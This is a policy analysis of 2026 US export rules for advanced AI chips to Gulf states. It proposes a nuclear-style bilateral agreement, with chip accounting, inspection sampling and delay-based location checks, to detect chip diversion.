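On July 14, 2026, the administration published a rule that took the UAE almost entirely out of the licensing system, moving it from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the Emirati government and approved companies could now get advanced computing items without a license. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American firms operating in the UAE, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. The rule also eased exports of military equipment and commercial satellites.

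The rule removed the legal basis for most of the earlier conditions. License conditions apply only when the exporter needs a license, so approved buyers whose purchases no longer require one can buy chips without accepting the conditions. Just Security concludes that G42 could now buy millions of chips without the security terms Commerce had imposed on earlier shipments.

#### The case for the change

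Freifeld links the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran and to the revenue American technology companies could expect. Just Security criticizes the rule but adds that officials probably wanted to restart stalled investments and reward a government that had supported Washington in the war with Iran. Officials may also have hoped to keep the UAE close while other American partnerships in the region were strained. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned, which would give Washington more say over it than over an ordinary foreign buyer.

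Licensing had also been slow. Eight months after approval, G42 had received only part of a modest order. A host that accepts strict conditions and then does not get the chips has little reason to keep accepting those conditions, and may look for another supplier.

#### The critics' case

Just Security's main objection is that the United States gave up control and got little in return. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Limits on Chinese customers' remote access were set by license conditions, so they lapsed with the licenses. American officials would also see less of what happened in Emirati data centers and have less authority to act there, which could make the theft of model weights harder to prevent or trace.

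The article also expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment. Washington does not have to agree, because no equal-terms clause applies here as it does in the UAE's nuclear agreement, but governments that have accepted tighter terms will still want to know why a neighbor did not have to. The United States moved the UAE to A:5 by regulation and could move it back the same way, so that status is less secure than the 2009 nuclear agreement, which neither side can change alone.

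### The November 2026 rule follows the customer

The administration closed part of this gap four months later. On November 16, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on November 19 as an "interim final rule", which means that it applies while the public can still comment, in this case until January 19, 2027.

The text uses "advanced Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" for the same chips that earlier rules called AI chips. A footnote explains that an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. The new name does not imply that anyone is using the chips to run a system more intelligent than people.

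#### Why renting had escaped control

Before November, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could generally rent one abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that selling computing power over a network was not an export. The customer received the results of a computation, but no hardware or controlled software crossed a border. BIS confirmed its conclusion in 2014.

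The new rule keeps much of that view and regulates the chips that the customer rents. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Under export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by declining to ask. BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers and those customers' indirect owners.

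The text of the restriction covers data centers anywhere, depending on where the customer comes from. A site in Abu Dhabi or Frankfurt therefore falls under it if it serves a large enough Chinese customer. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the restriction as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

#### How much computing power is significant

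BIS set the threshold at a total TPP of 12,000,000, which equals about 760 H100s rated at 15,800 each. That is less than half a percent of the 200,000-GPU cluster that Egan reports for Grok 4, so the rule applies long before a customer could train a leading model at a competitive speed. Smaller customers can still rent chips for everyday work without anyone needing a license.

Computing power counts toward the threshold if it comes from one data center or from several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a single system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count the sites' computing power together. Under the rule's wording, a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites without reaching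 the threshold at any of them. Training one large model that way would be hard, but the company could run many copies of a finished model, since each copy can work alone.

The duty continues after delivery. Suppose an operator in Norway buys 5,000 H100s for local businesses and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary. Those 1,000 chips would have a total TPP of about 15.8 million, so the operator would need a license first, even if it had bought the chips secondhand and had never dealt with the original exporter. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

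BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them a comparable security threat. The exemption depends on what the tenant is running, which an operator may find difficult to confirm because a cluster used to rank videos could be training a language model later the same day.

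#### Five more countries need licenses

The rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

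BIS has also warned host governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements, a less favorable country group or a ban on exports to particular companies. A government could therefore lose access to chips for failing to police its data centers, even though it never signed a promise to do so. The warning gives host governments a reason to prevent evasion that ordinary license conditions do not, but they have no agreed standard to meet and no procedure for contesting a finding against them.

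#### The reasons and the objections

The administration mainly argues that remote access had undermined the controls on physical shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the change as aligning the rules for remote access and physical shipments in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The text of the rule lists weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses it aims to prevent. Unusually, the press release also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is consistent with the former official's account of disagreements within the administration.

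The rule is legally weak in how it treats earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster considers several of BIS's claims about their legal status "contestable," and operators can answer that BIS had treated such rentals as outside its rules since 2009. Congress has worked on separate legislation about remote access, which could strengthen the legal basis for BIS's authority.

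The November rule makes part of Just Security's complaint outdated for the UAE. An approved Emirati company can still import chips without a license, but it now needs one before renting a Chinese customer more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. But the rule concerns customers and their owners, and it does not appear to restore the site security and reporting conditions that Commerce had attached to earlier shipments.

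The rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the separate control on model weights. That control had never taken practical effect, but American export rules now protect weights on foreign servers mainly through any security terms attached to the chips, and few such terms remain in the UAE.

### The Qatar deal and Pax Silica

On November 23, four days after the rule took effect, Commerce announced an agreement with Qatar's government in which Commerce promised to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The total is three times the highest national cap in the diffusion rule, although approved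 companies could have exceeded that cap.

The announcement gives somewhat more detail about security than the one for G42 and Humain. The deal sets requirements for physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks, in which an operator must establish who its tenants are and who owns them. BIS will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". Commerce made this deal with Qatar's government, whereas the 2025 approvals went to two companies. Commerce did not explain which duties fall on the government and which on the operators, though this would determine whom Washington could hold responsible if a tenant lied about its ownership.

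Commerce justified the deal mostly on economic grounds, citing tens of billions of dollars in chip sales, Qatari investment in the United States and a $2.4 billion American trade surplus with Qatar. It also argued that the exports would secure America's position as the leading AI power. The share reserved for American operators supports that claim better than the trade figures do, since companies under American jurisdiction would run two-thirds of the chips if Qatar used its full allowance. Two days later, The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) reported that the two countries had signed further documents on AI and critical minerals.

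Sales to the region are likely to keep growing. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reported on December 1 that Nvidia's partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its GPUs in Israel by 2030.

Qatar, Israel and the UAE also belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that the State Department launched in December 2025 to strengthen supply chains for chips, critical minerals and energy. The United States and nine partners signed the group's San Francisco Declaration on November 15, 2026. According to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), the declaration sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protection and proposes five working groups, including one on security hubs. Pax Silica could give governments a place to negotiate common rules for data centers, but agreeing on what is sensitive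 does not give them a right to inspect it.

### What the public can see of the security terms

The amount of published detail varies with the host, and the Gulf deals consist mostly of numbers of chips and general descriptions of security.

| Host state | License needed for advanced AI chips? | Published quantity | Published security terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Not for the government and approved companies | No limit since July 2026 | The general rule on customers tied to embargoed countries |
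| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents for Humain | "Security and reporting requirements", without details; the general customer rule |
| Qatar | Yes | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks, without details; the general customer rule |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes, with an exemption for American-owned companies | No national cap | Reporting for exempt exports; the general customer rule |

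The general customer rule is the only one of these terms that is public in full. In its announcements for Humain and Qatar, Commerce did not explain whether American officials may enter a data center, how often operators must report, how anyone would count the chips or what would happen after a violation. It also did not mention location verification, the subject of the Chip Security Act.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a site's locks, networks and staff checks would help a thief, and companies do not want competitors to see their customer lists. But Commerce could publish whether it has a right to inspect, and how much notice it must give, without causing either problem. The 2009 nuclear agreement with the UAE publicly sets out when American inspectors could visit and what they could examine, without revealing how security works at the Barakah nuclear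 plant.

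## What would a nuclear-style agreement for compute say?

The UAE presents its 2009 nuclear agreement as a reason to trust it with AI chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists the agreement under the heading "Track Record of Trust". An agreement on compute could follow the same plan and turn each condition of Section 123 into a promise about chips. One possible wording is:

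| Nuclear condition | Possible compute clause |
|---|---|
| Safeguards that outlast the agreement | Checks on a supplied chip continue until the operator destroys it or both governments agree that it no longer matters. |
| Safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activity | The host reports every cluster above an agreed size, whoever made the chips. |
| Peaceful use | The host keeps listed customers off supplied chips and forbids listed uses, such as weapons design and cyberattacks. |
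| Right of return | If the host seriously breaks the agreement, the supplier may buy back the chips or disable them. |
| Consent to retransfer | Nobody moves, sells or lends a supplied chip without the supplier's consent. Renting a large amount of computing power to a foreign customer counts as a transfer. |
| Physical protection | Operators meet a published standard for guarding servers, networks and model weights. |
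| Consent to enrichment or reprocessing | Nobody trains a model on supplied chips with more than an agreed number of calculations unless the supplier consents. |
| Approval of plutonium storage | The supplier approves each site that holds the weights of a model above that threshold. |
| Conditions on what sensitive technology produces | If the supplier shares chipmaking technology, the same terms cover the chips that the host makes with it. |

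### Moving, guarding and making chips

Consent to resale or relocation would be the easiest clause to adopt, because a chip is in only one place at a time and exporters already understand rules on re-export. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) would have required such consent even in the closest allied countries. Before using the main license exception, a buyer there would have had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the allied group without permission from BIS. A practical clause would also need standing permission for repairs, since operators routinely send failed chips back to the maker.

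The sentence on renting has no nuclear counterpart, because plutonium, unlike computing power, cannot be obtained remotely. The November 2026 rule already restricts large rentals to companies tied to China and other embargoed countries. An agreement could adopt the same threshold and add the host government's promise to enforce it.

An agreement could easily include a security standard, but the standard may be hard to meet. Haydn Belfield reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. A host could fairly object to a standard that American companies did not meet at home. Approving each storage site would also become burdensome once many data centers ran the same model.

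Hosts do not yet make advanced chips, so the clause on chipmaking technology would matter mainly in the future. Mohammed Soliman (2025), in *From Crude to Compute*, raises the possibility that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could build in the Gulf. American export law can already cover some goods made abroad with American technology, under the foreign direct product rules. With the clause, the host government would also promise to help enforce those rules.

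### Barred uses and other suppliers' chips

Section 123 forbids any military use of supplied items, but a compute agreement with a Gulf state probably could not. These states are American military partners, and a government that buys American air defenses would expect to run their software on American chips. The agreement would therefore need to list the specific uses it forbids. Some would be hard to define, since the same AI system can look for flaws in a program to repair them or to exploit them. A list of barred customers would be easier to enforce, because an operator can demand ownership records before it signs a contract.

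Reporting every large cluster would be a bigger commitment for a host than the matching nuclear condition, because most countries that buy reactors have already accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material under the NPT, and no comparable treaty covers chips. Without this clause, a host could keep its promises about American chips while using Chinese ones to serve barred customers. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hannan Hussain, New Lines Institute, 2026) notes that Huawei has looked for buyers of its older AI chips in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Washington could reasonably ask how many clusters of Chinese chips a host has, but it would have a weaker claim to inspect chips that the United States had neither made nor sold.

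### Permission to train large models

An agreement could set its threshold for training at 10²⁶ calculations, the figure used in the diffusion rule. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its rated speed would reach that in about a month. Qatar's national AI company may receive up to 100,000 advanced chips under the November deal, so it could cross the threshold several times a year.

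A fixed threshold would soon be outdated. Egan cites research finding that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about one-eighth as many in two years, and a host could then train it without the supplier's approval. The threshold should fall over time if the supplier worries about what a model can do, but rise as American developers train larger models if it worries that the host will catch up with them. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they cover only a few leading systems. Negotiators would have to agree on which danger the clause addresses before choosing a number. Enrichment limits don't need this kind of adjustment, because uranium enriched to 20 percent is as far from weapons grade today as it was in 1978.

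Separate consent for every run would also be slow and could expose commercial secrets. Belfield suggests that a developer might eventually have to submit evidence of a model's expected abilities, risks and security to its own regulator before training. An Emirati company would be more reluctant to show such plans to the US government, because it competes with American companies. Japan's 30-year consent to reprocessing suggests a partial solution. The agreement could approve American tenants and named Emirati projects in advance and require individual decisions only for unusual runs.

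A host could instead follow the UAE's nuclear example and give up large training runs, using models that others had trained. Egan favors giving partners better access to AI applications partly because this would reduce their demand for frontier compute of their own. Buying access to a leading model usually costs far less than training one, much as buying reactor fuel costs less than enriching uranium. But a country can store several years' supply of reactor fuel, whereas a foreign company can cut off access to its model in a day.

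### How long the terms last and how they end

AI chips wear out or become uneconomic within a few years, so permanent safeguards would be unnecessary. But the agreement should not set a fixed expiry date for each chip, because an operator may sell old chips cheaply to someone who values computing power more than efficiency, and a large number of them could still do sensitive work. Checks that last until the chip is destroyed would cover these resales, though they would require keeping records on equipment with little commercial value.

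Chips are easier to return than a running reactor, because workers can unplug the servers and fly them out. But the government the supplier was accusing would have to let it into the building. In Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich asks how much control remains once the hardware is in a desert thousands of miles away. If the agreement copied the UAE's nuclear terms, the United States would also have to pay fair market value for the chips it took back. A large new cluster could cost billions of dollars, and the price would be highest when the chips were most useful. Disabling the chips remotely would avoid the need to retrieve them, but the host would have to accept a mechanism inside the chips before delivery.

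### Who controls a model trained on supplied chips?

The weights of a model trained on supplied chips are the nearest equivalent of the plutonium made in a supplied reactor. A matching clause might read: "Without the supplier's consent, the host will not allow anyone to transfer or publish the weights of a model trained above the threshold on supplied chips." The developer would own the model and could use it at home, much as a reactor operator keeps its used fuel but needs American consent to reprocess it or send it abroad.

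The diffusion rule went almost this far. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If a foreign data center trained such a model on controlled chips, American export law applied to the weights, and to any fine-tuned or compressed version, wherever they went. According to LexBlog, BIS did this because many foreign organizations train advanced models on chips produced with American technology. An Emirati developer would have needed a license or an exception even to give its weights to another company in the UAE. BIS planned to refuse most applications except those for a list of close allies, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. No host ever had to comply with this part of the rule.

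Hosts would probably resist this clause more than any other, because a government that buys chips to develop its own AI wants the weights above all. Countries buy power reactors for electricity, and few want the plutonium. The supplier's contribution is also less direct than in the nuclear case. Reactor fuel physically turns into plutonium, but no part of a chip ends up in a model, and the host may have provided the data, engineers and electricity. American officials could answer that the model would not exist without the chips. The United States uses similar reasoning to control chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology.

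The two governments could not divide their rights over a model in proportion to the American share of the inputs, as they do with plutonium. If a developer trained a model partly on Nvidia chips and partly on Huawei chips, the United States would have rights over the whole model or none of it. The agreement could require consent only when American chips had done more than half the calculations, but a developer approaching that threshold would then have a reason to finish training on Chinese chips.

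Copying would make the clause hard to enforce. A government that hands over plutonium no longer has it, but one that deletes model weights may have kept another copy. Under the diffusion rule, a developer could also escape the control by publishing its weights, which would give the model to everyone, including China. The draft clause forbids publication without consent, but a single violation would be irreversible. The clause also would not cover distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a comparable model at much lower cost, because the new model contains none of the original weights.

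The clause would change little for American tenants, because the United States can regulate those companies directly. The dispute would mainly concern national companies such as G42, Humain and Qatar's QAI. They might accept a narrower clause that required consent only for publication and for transfers to embargoed countries, and that expired after five years. If the computation needed to train an equivalent model keeps halving every eight months, it would by then be less than 1 percent of the original amount. The host would still be accepting a foreign veto over its own model, so it would probably want something in return, such as a firm commitment to supply chips.

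### What existing proposals offer hosts

The main proposals borrow parts of this bargain, but none follows Section 123 condition by condition. Egan's proposal comes closest in form, with separate agreements between governments that reflect each partner's ambitions and risks. Hosts would get chips, AI applications and joint projects in other countries in return for accepting security standards, customer checks and measures against smuggling. The diffusion rule's security requirements would be a starting point.

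Egan would keep the largest training projects in the United States and its closest allies and offer other partners "subfrontier" computing power. This limit may be difficult to maintain in Abu Dhabi. Egan cites an estimate that training a leading model could require five gigawatts by 2030, which is the planned size of the whole campus. If so, the campus would be large enough to train one, and the United States would have to limit what tenants did there. Egan also wants to offer hosts confidential computing, which encrypts data even while a chip is working on it, so that the cloud provider cannot read it. This would answer a host's fear of American surveillance but make it harder for the operator to check that tenants obeyed limits on use.

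Hussain proposes a two-tier scheme for the UAE that would track how often chips are diverted and when. In the first tier, Washington would compare the number of chips bought by approved Emirati companies with how often it suspected diversion to China, and use the result to set the size of later shipments. In the second, intelligence agencies would report transfers early enough for officials to adjust licenses, and would distinguish smuggling from legitimate Emirati work with China on older chips. The UAE would accept location trackers, report on the state of the chips between shipments and use its own export controls to stop diversion. In return, it would get a continuing supply of chips, possibly through 2030.

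This proposal gives the host a reason to behave well after each delivery, which a single large approval does not. But it judges the host by suspected diversions, so a host that hid them well would look better than one that reported them honestly. It also mainly covers chips that leave the country, and would not show whether a barred customer was using chips remotely. Its main sanction, shrinking the next shipment, became much weaker in July 2026, when approved Emirati companies stopped needing licenses. Washington would have to restore the license requirement before it could impose that sanction.

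In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposes a group of countries instead of a series of bilateral deals. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, protect model weights and help keep dangerous systems from non-members. Poorer members could receive subsidized access to models, computing capacity reserved for running them, help with local development, or cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software. The United States would have to regulate its own developers, whereas a 123 agreement puts most of the duties on the recipient. A host might find that fairer, but Congress would have to pass rules for American companies, which it has not yet done. O'Keefe also warns that a country could take the shared chips and weights and then leave the agreement.

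Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement," modeled on the NPT, under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulations. A host country would give up some freedom to set its own AI policy in exchange for access to chips on the same terms as other certified countries. With common terms, countries would bargain less over what their neighbors received. However, the agency does not exist, and Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

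Soliman puts more weight on what the Gulf states would receive: a formal compact with the United States, the status of trusted AI allies, and faster approvals for chips and investments. In return, they would provide energy and capital, build on American technology, and accept conditions on where that technology is located and who uses it. Soliman argues that strict controls would delay construction that both sides need. The proposal leaves open what would happen if a trusted ally broke its promises, which a nuclear agreement has to specify.

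### A published agreement or a confidential license

Publication lets outsiders find weaknesses in an agreement before it takes effect. When the United States and Saudi Arabia signed their nuclear agreement in July 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the American statement named no specific safeguards. After the agreement went to Congress and the administration released the main text, the Arms Control Association (2026) could examine the limits on inspections and enrichment. Nobody outside government and the companies can examine the terms for G42 and Humain in the same way. Even a published agreement may not be fully disclosed, since the Saudi side letters remain secret.

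There is also a commercial case for openness. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urges Commerce to publish its security requirements so that chipmakers and data center operators can invest with more certainty and all trusted partners follow the same standards. A host preparing to spend tens of billions of dollars would also know what it had to do to keep receiving chips. Legislative review adds another check, because an administration has to defend its terms to people who did not negotiate them. No law requires such a review for chips, so Congress would first have to create the procedure.

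The strongest argument for licenses is speed. The UAE's nuclear agreement took almost seven months to enter into force after it reached Congress, about as long as the capacity of the world's largest AI data center takes to double. Chips lose much of their value during a legislative delay, and a threshold negotiated for one generation of chips may be wrong for the next. BIS can change its terms much faster. It filed the November 2026 rule on a Monday and put it into effect that Thursday. Confidential licenses can also include details about a site's defenses that no government would want to publish.

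Licenses have not always been fast in practice, as G42's long wait for a full delivery shows. Their flexibility can also make safeguards as easy to weaken as to strengthen. The July 2026 rule on the UAE, for example, weakened them without a vote in Congress.

Nuclear trade uses both an agreement for the lasting promises and a license for each export. A compute agreement could publicly state the host's duties, the supplier's right to inspect and the consequences of a violation. The two governments could revise the training threshold every year in an annex, and site plans and customer names could stay confidential in the licenses. Congress would review the main promises once, without holding up each shipment. The UAE would have little reason to sign while its approved companies can buy chips without a license, unless it wanted protection against a later administration that might end that privilege.

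## Can AI chips be accounted for like nuclear material?

An agreement that forbids a host from moving chips without consent works only if someone can detect that chips are missing. In the nuclear field, losses are detected through material accountancy, in which operators measure and record nuclear material so that any loss appears as a discrepancy in the records. Chips are much easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Deciding how many missing chips should raise an alarm, confirming that a chip is the one on the list, and tracking chips through dealers before they reach a data center are harder.

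### How the books work in a nuclear plant

A country with nuclear facilities divides them into material balance areas. Each area is a place, such as a reactor, a storage vault or one part of a fuel factory, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and periodically determine what is inside. The operator records every receipt and shipment. The national authority passes these records to the IAEA, which can compare one site's recorded shipments with another's recorded receipts.

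About once a year, the operator takes stock. Staff stop or slow the work, empty the equipment as far as they can, and list every item and batch in the area with its location, form and weight. Inspectors check a selection from this inventory listing against what they find on the shelves. The operator then closes the books with a simple equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

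Suppose an area starts the year with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 310. It should then hold 110 kilograms. If the operator finds 108, two kilograms are unaccounted for. They may be stuck in pipes, discarded with the waste or stolen, or they may never have arrived because a scale read too high when the material came in. The gap is two kilograms in every case, so inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain a gap of that size.

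Inspectors also need to know how large a loss to look for. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6, but the IAEA's figure allows for losses during manufacture. The IAEA also sets a "timeliness goal" for how soon inspectors should detect the loss, based roughly on how long a government would need to turn the material into a weapon.

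| Material | Significant quantity | Standard timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

### Powders and liquids are the hard part

Accountancy is fairly easy at an ordinary power reactor, where the fuel comes in numbered metal assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid, moves the plutonium through tanks and pipes as a liquid, and then turns it into powder. Every figure in the material balance is therefore a measurement with its own error.

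A large plant might separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the standard error in its yearly balance is 1 percent, that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want a 95 percent chance of catching a real loss, they must set the alarm at about 1.65 times the standard error, and the true loss must exceed the alarm level by the same margin. The smallest loss they could reliably detect is therefore 3.3 times 80 kilograms, or about 264 kilograms, enough for some 33 bombs.

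More frequent balances make smaller losses detectable. In one month, the same plant handles about 670 kilograms, so a 1 percent error is under 7 kilograms and the detectable loss falls to about 22 kilograms. But this is still nearly three significant quantities, and a patient government could take less than that each month. Alarming gaps also appear at plants where nobody has diverted material. In 2003, Japanese officials reported that 206 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for at the Tokai reprocessing plant after 25 years. They later cut the figure to 59 kilograms by estimating how much had gone into waste, stuck to pieces of fuel cladding or decayed. Inspectors cannot settle such cases from the numbers alone, so at these plants they also rely on seals, cameras and frequent visits.

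### A data center can count its chips exactly

A data center resembles a store of fuel assemblies much more than a reprocessing plant. Every advanced chip has a serial number, and recent Nvidia data center chips also contain a secret cryptographic key that can be used to verify their identity electronically. A building or a single hall could serve as the material balance area. If it starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 5,000 and ships out 5,000, it should still hold 100,000. A count of 99,940 would mean that 60 chips were missing or that someone had made a clerical mistake, since instrument error could not explain the gap.

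Failed chips are the weak point in this kind of accounting. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, a site of this size would remove 5,000 of them, and a dishonest operator could report working chips as scrap and sell them. Nuclear operators could misreport waste in the same way, and they have to measure what they discard. A data center could either return each failed chip to its maker, which would confirm the serial number, or destroy the chip in front of a witness. Returning chips would cost little while they are under warranty, since operators already send failed ones back.

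Accounting also has to begin before chips reach the data center. A chip usually passes from its designer to a server vendor, and sometimes through a distributor, before an operator receives it. If a vendor reports shipping 10,000 chips to a buyer who lists only 9,000, anyone with both lists can see the mismatch. The IAEA has both lists for nuclear material, but no comparable office has them for every chip sold abroad. BIS can demand reports as a condition of a license, but approved Emirati companies no longer need licenses. A register of serial numbers, updated at each sale, would fill this gap without on-site inspections. It would also contain commercially valuable information about who is buying what, so companies would want strict rules on access.

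### How many chips would an inspector have to check?

An inspector who wants to verify a list of 100,000 chips does not have to look at all of them. Nuclear inspectors choose items at random from the inventory listing, and the same calculation works for chips. Let *N* be the number of chips on the list, *d* the number that are missing and *n* the number the inspector asks to see. Any particular missing chip has a chance of *n*/*N* of being among those chosen, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − *n*/*N*. The inspector finds nothing wrong only if all *d* missing chips escape, and the chance of that is about (1 − *n*/*N*) multiplied by itself *d* times. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing the diversion, gives:

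*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

For a 95 percent chance of detection, β is 0.05. The table assumes that each check takes five minutes and that an inspector works 40 hours a week.

| Missing from 100,000 | Chips to check | Inspector's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | 3 days |
| 100 | about 2,950 | 6 weeks |
| 10 | about 25,900 | 1 year |

The number of checks an inspector needs depends mainly on the share of chips that is missing. If 1 percent are missing, about 300 checks are enough whether the site has 100,000 chips or a million. Small thefts take more checks to find because the inspector has to check a large part of the site to find even one missing chip.

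The calculation holds only if the inspector chooses the chips at random after the operator has handed over a final list. An operator who knew the choice in advance could ensure those chips were present. The inspector should also pick individual serial numbers, since a rack can look complete from the outside with one chip gone from each server. The calculation also fails if missing chips can be replaced with ones borrowed from a neighboring site, which is a reason to inspect nearby sites on the same day.

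A copied label, or a dead chip left in place of a working one, can also fool a check. If checks caught such substitutes only half the time, the inspector would need about 600 checks instead of 300 to detect that 1,000 chips were missing. Testing a chip's identity with its internal key is much more reliable than reading its label, provided that nobody has extracted the key. Software could run this test on all 100,000 chips within minutes, and an inspector could then use the physical checks to confirm that the replies came from chips in the hall.

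### What would count as a significant quantity of chips?

The table gives no guidance on whether 10 missing chips matter or only 1,000. One way to choose a number is to calculate how many chips could train a model of a given size in a given time. If a chip is rated at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and a training run achieves 40 percent of this, or 10¹⁵, the chip performs 7.8 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A run of 10²⁶ operations, the diffusion rule's threshold, would therefore need about 13,000 chips.

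If 13,000 chips disappeared from a site of 100,000, an inspector would need about 23 random checks for a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss. A significant quantity set on this basis would be easy to verify, but an operator could lose thousands of chips without failing the test. The November 2026 rule on renting to Chinese customers sets a far lower limit, equal to about 300 of these faster chips. An inspector would need about 990 checks for the same chance of detecting a loss of that size.

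Governments have not agreed on any such number, because the number of chips needed depends on the amount of training and how long it can take. The same training could be done with about 3,200 chips in a year or 39,000 in a month. Matching the 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations that Egan reports for Grok 4 would take more than 80,000 chips for 90 days. Plutonium is different because a bomb needs a minimum mass to sustain a chain reaction, whereas a developer with 12,000 chips instead of 13,000 gets the same model about a week later. For other uses, such as running a finished model to look for software flaws, there may be no useful minimum.

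The number of chips would also keep falling, whereas the IAEA has used the same figure for plutonium, 8 kilograms, for decades. At the rate Egan cites for the fall in computation needed for training, today's 13,000 chips would become about 1,600 in two years, and faster chips would reduce the number further.

The country losing the chips would also usually not be the one using them. The IAEA sets its goals for each country because it fears that the government there will build a bomb. With chips, the fear is that smugglers will collect them in China from many places. If ten hosts each lost 1,300 chips this way, China would gain a significant quantity even though no single host had lost one. The supplier would need to add up losses across all hosts, which again requires a common register.

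Inspectors must also detect losses quickly, because a stolen chip needs no chemical processing and can be in use within weeks, once someone has shipped it and plugged it in. Monthly checks might find the loss when a 90-day training run was one-third complete. By then the supplier could do little about the chips in China, though it could still withhold the next delivery to the host. A threshold of about 1,000 chips, reviewed every year, would be arbitrary but a reasonable compromise, because it is well below what a large training run needs today and an inspector could test for a loss of that size in three days.

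### Checking location by signal delay

Location verification could watch for losses between visits. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends a chip an unpredictable number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its internal key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 on each leg, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. (Radio signals are faster, which makes the strict limit 1,500 kilometers.)

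The method is reliable because nobody can speed up a signal beyond these limits. A dishonest host could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but could not make it seem closer. The supplier therefore does not have to trust the host's network. A chip in Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, could not answer an Abu Dhabi server through fiber in less than 60 milliseconds. Replies to servers in several cities further narrow the area where the chip could be.

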